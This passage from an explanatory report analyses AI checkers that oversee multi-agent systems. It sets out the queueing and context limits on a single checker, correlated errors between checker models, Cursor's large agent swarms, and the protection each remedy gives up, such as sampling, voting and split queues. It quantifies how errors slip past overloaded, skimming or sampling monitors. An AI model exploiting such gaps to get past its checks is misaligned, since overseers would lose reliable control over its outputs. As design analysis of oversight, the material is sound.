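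This gives only a minimum, because a checker that has misread the contract will consistently accept "the client owes £14,800" and reject "the client does not owe £14,800", and so never contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, such mistakes can't be distinguished from correct agreement. The only upper limit is the rate at which the two checkers accept the same claim, which is far too high to be useful.

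Two models may make the same error because they are similar or because the question leads many models to the same wrong answer. To separate these causes, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer and adjusts for how often other models give it too. This helps in picking checkers that differ from each other. Making the same adjustment when measuring e would be a mistake, because a wrong invoice goes out whether the shared error comes from similar checkers or a misleading contract. Knight and Leveson likewise counted every joint failure in their test of independence, whatever its cause.

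Finally, a measured e soon goes out of date. A provider can change a model without telling its customers, and outsiders usually can't find out which training data two models share. An attacker who knows which contracts confuse the panel can submit more of them, and then an average over ordinary work is too optimistic. If the test gives every checker clean evidence, it also misses the failures that a corrupted calendar would cause.

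He and Yu suggest that a measurement should expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, prompt, tool or data source changes. Until the tester repeats the measurement, the system either requires approval from all but f of the checkers or passes the decision to a person.

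## How a single checker limits speed and scale

A checker that never makes a mistake can still be too slow. This problem is separate from the single point of failure because it depends on how many outputs the checker can read. A bigger budget can cover coordination overhead, such as the 285% that Kim and colleagues measured in centralized teams, but adding agents does not speed up the system once every output is waiting for the same checker.

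### When the checker saturates

Suppose each sub-agent returns an output every T minutes and the checker takes s minutes to review one. N agents then return N/T outputs a minute, while the checker can review at most 1/s. The two rates are equal when

N = T / s

With T = 10 and s = 1, the checker saturates at ten agents. The consultancy's four agents keep it busy 40% of the time.

Delays build up well before saturation because outputs arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing formula gives the average time from an output's arrival to the checker's verdict:

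time per review = s / (1 − load)

The load, Ns/T, is the share of time the checker is busy. A review takes 5 minutes on average with eight agents and 10 minutes with nine. With ten, there is no stable average because the checker has no spare time to clear a backlog.

The formula assumes that outputs arrive at random, at an average rate that stays the same when the checker falls behind. It also assumes that the checker handles one output at a time and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for human reviewers that allows any spread of review times. If c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean, then:

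time per review = s + s × (load / (1 − load)) × (1 + c²) / 2

| Agents | Every review takes 1 minute (c = 0) | Exponential times (c = 1) | A few very long reviews (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 8 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 9 | 5.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A few contracts that take a long time to check can therefore more than double the average delay, even if the average review still takes one minute.

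The arrival assumption fails if each agent waits for a verdict before starting its next task. The backlog then stops growing, because no agent can have more than one output in the queue, but extra agents add very little throughput. With 20 agents, each would work for ten minutes and then wait about ten more for its verdict, and the checker would still complete only one review a minute.

Running several copies of each sub-agent multiplies the checker's load. If a task takes T = 10 minutes, checking one copy takes s = 1 minute, and the checker reads all three copies of each task, it saturates at T/(3s), or just over three tasks at a time. With five copies, the limit is two tasks. The Six Sigma Agent can run up to 13 copies of one step, and a checker that read them all would need 13 minutes for every ten minutes of work on a single task. Ordinary software can avoid most of this load by comparing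 the copies' answers and passing only the winning one to the checker.

### The limits of the checker's context

Language models read quickly, so an AI checker may run out of context (the text it can consider at once) before it runs out of time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that typically directs three to five subagents. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. About 28 research reports of 7,100 tokens each, or four coding records of 49,400 tokens each, would fill that context.

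Those average lengths come from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 18 models could judge whether a piece of work met one stated requirement. Each score is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge recognised and the share of unmet ones that it caught. The best score was 94.7 out of 100 on the reports and 89.4 on the longer coding records. People's scores also fell, from 94.5 to 90.5, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

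A checker can save time by judging several requirements at once, but when Peng and colleagues tested this on coding records, every model became less accurate. Scores often fell by more than ten points with four or five requirements per call. On the reports, scores changed only slightly, with some rising and others falling.

Extra material can worsen a model's performance even when there is plenty of room for it. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models proposed software changes and measured what share of the problems flagged by human reviewers they found. With only the changes and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31%. All eight did worse as Kumar added information about the surrounding code, even though the longest prompts had only about 2,500 tokens.

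A coordinator can also mix up its agents. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) tested a coordinator that answered questions from several agents while holding all their notes in its context. It was right 60% of the time with three agents, 39% with five and 21% with ten. When it saw only the notes of the agent asking, plus a short summary of the others, it was right at least 90% of the time.

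Those agents followed scripts. With real language-model agents, the coordinator that saw everything was right about 63% of the time with both three and five agents, so the steep decline may not be typical. Separating the notes still added 17 to 20 percentage points. But the coordinator then handles one agent at a time while the others wait, so this remedy eases the context limit but slows the system. A summary may also leave out the figure a checker needs to notice that the covering letter and the invoice disagree.

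A slow checker can become a safety problem when it is under pressure to clear its queue. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a rational reviewer reads only drafts whose apparent chance of error exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises as the queue grows. In one worked example, it rose from 11% to 33% when risky drafts became more common, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would go out unread. Shortening an AI checker's reviews involves a similar tradeoff. If skimming halves the review time but doubles b from 20% to 40%, the example checker can serve twice as many agents, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 2.3% to 4.5%.

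### Experience with large teams

In Anthropic's system, the lead agent waits for a whole set of subagents to finish before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole system. If four subagents have independent, exponentially distributed run times averaging ten minutes each, the slowest takes about 21 minutes on average. Anthropic also suggests letting subagents save long outputs as files and send the lead agent only a reference. This uses less of the lead agent's context and avoids errors in retelling, but the lead agent must still open the file to check the output.

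Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes coding software, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. At first the agents coordinated through a shared file that only one could lock at a time, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Cursor later separated planners from workers and added an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes. According to Lin, the integrator "created more bottlenecks than it solved", and Cursor removed it.

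A second account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that hundreds of workers had to go through this one checker. The system eventually made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour, which would leave a single checker 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor's engineer told the blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

Requiring every commit to be completely correct also slowed the system down. One small error could stop all progress while many agents tried to fix it at once, so Cursor let some errors through for other agents to repair later. Lin reports, without giving a figure, that the error rate stayed small and steady. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release, which works for code that nobody is using yet but would come too late for errors in invoices that have already been sent.

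Removing the gate caused problems that became clearer in a later test, in which Cursor's agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its manual. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares the old system with a new one. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. But it produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and Cursor had to stop it. After four hours, the new system had produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts and passed 80% of the tests.

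The new system has more checking but no single gate. A neutral agent resolves conflicts, and several reviewers look at different material, such as a worker's full record, its output alone or only the finished code. Lin suspects these reviews did much to maintain quality. Cursor changed many other things at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much the reviews contributed.

Few systems in everyday use are this large or this independent. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In such systems, the person is likely to become the bottleneck before the AI checker does.

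### What each remedy costs in protection

The next table uses the same figures, with an output from each agent every ten minutes and one minute per review.

| Arrangement | Agents at saturation | What one faulty checker can let through |
|---|---|---|
| One checker reads everything | 10 | any wrong output |
| Software tests halve the review time | 20 | any wrong output that passes the tests |
| One checker reads a random 20% | 50 | any wrong output, and 80% of outputs skip it anyway |
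| Ten group checkers under a top checker | 100 | its own group's errors, or conflicts between groups if it is the top checker |
| Three checkers divide the outputs | 30 | wrong outputs in its third |
| Three checkers vote on every output | 10 | nothing unless a second checker also errs |

Only voting removes the single point of failure, and it doesn't increase the number of agents the system can support.

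**Automatic tests** that only discard bad outputs raise the limit slightly. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the tests catch half of those, the checker still has to read 95% of the outputs, so the limit rises from 10 agents to 10.5. Letting software verify the arithmetic, dates and recipient helps more, because the checker doesn't have to check them and each review is shorter. This doesn't weaken protection if the software is reliable. But if outputs that pass the tests skip the review, an invoice with correct arithmetic but the wrong hours will go out.

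**Random sampling** becomes unavoidable when there is too much to read. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes the same limit in scientific publishing, where reviewers can verify only some claims once the work of checking exceeds their capacity. If the checker reads a share r of the outputs, it catches a particular wrong one with probability r(1 − b). The chance that it misses k wrong outputs from the same agent is:

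(1 − r(1 − b))^k

| Share checked | A particular wrong output gets through | Ten wrong outputs all get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 84% | 17% |
| 10% | 92% | 43% |

These figures use b = 20% and assume that the checker judges each output independently. Sampling is much better at finding an unreliable agent than at stopping a particular error. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the checker reads a fifth of all outputs, 8.6% of the released outputs are still wrong. The consultancy could reasonably sample internal notes while checking every email to a client.

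A designer may also want to send doubtful outputs to a person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to manage human review of AI output, points out that any route around the main queue needs its own capacity, or a second queue will form. Eight agents return 48 outputs an hour, and the example checker rejects 12.5% of them, so the person would receive six an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, the person could handle at most six an hour, and their queue would never reach a stable length.

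**Group checkers** under a top checker allow the largest teams. If each group combines its work into one result every ten minutes, the top checker can handle ten groups of ten agents at full capacity. But it sees only the combined results, so it will probably miss an error that a group's own checker has accepted. The group checkers can't see problems between groups. In Cursor's old system, planners working separately built three different SQL packages for the same database, and each package could have passed a checker that saw only that one.

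The design by Laws and Nita-Rotaru forms many small teams and has no top checker for the whole network. Each place in a team goes to whichever of two suitable agents reports belonging to fewer teams. In the star layout, each team still depends on its own orchestrator.

Parallel checkers that each take some of the outputs increase capacity in proportion to their number. They also shorten the wait if they share one queue. With 24 agents and three checkers, the average time per review is about 2.1 minutes, compared with 5 minutes if each checker has its own queue of eight agents.

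However, each output still has only one checker. A faulty checker affects a third of the outputs instead of all of them, but with three checkers, it is more likely that at least one is faulty. The probability is 14% if each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty. If they run on similar models, all three may fail on the same kind of contract. Revised outputs should also go back to the checker that rejected them, since a more lenient checker might accept an error that hasn't been fixed.

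A system that needs both speed and protection must have enough checkers for both. Nine checkers in three panels of three could serve up to 30 agents, and each panel could outvote one faulty member. The consultancy has only four agents, so three checkers could each read every output and be busy only 40% of the time.
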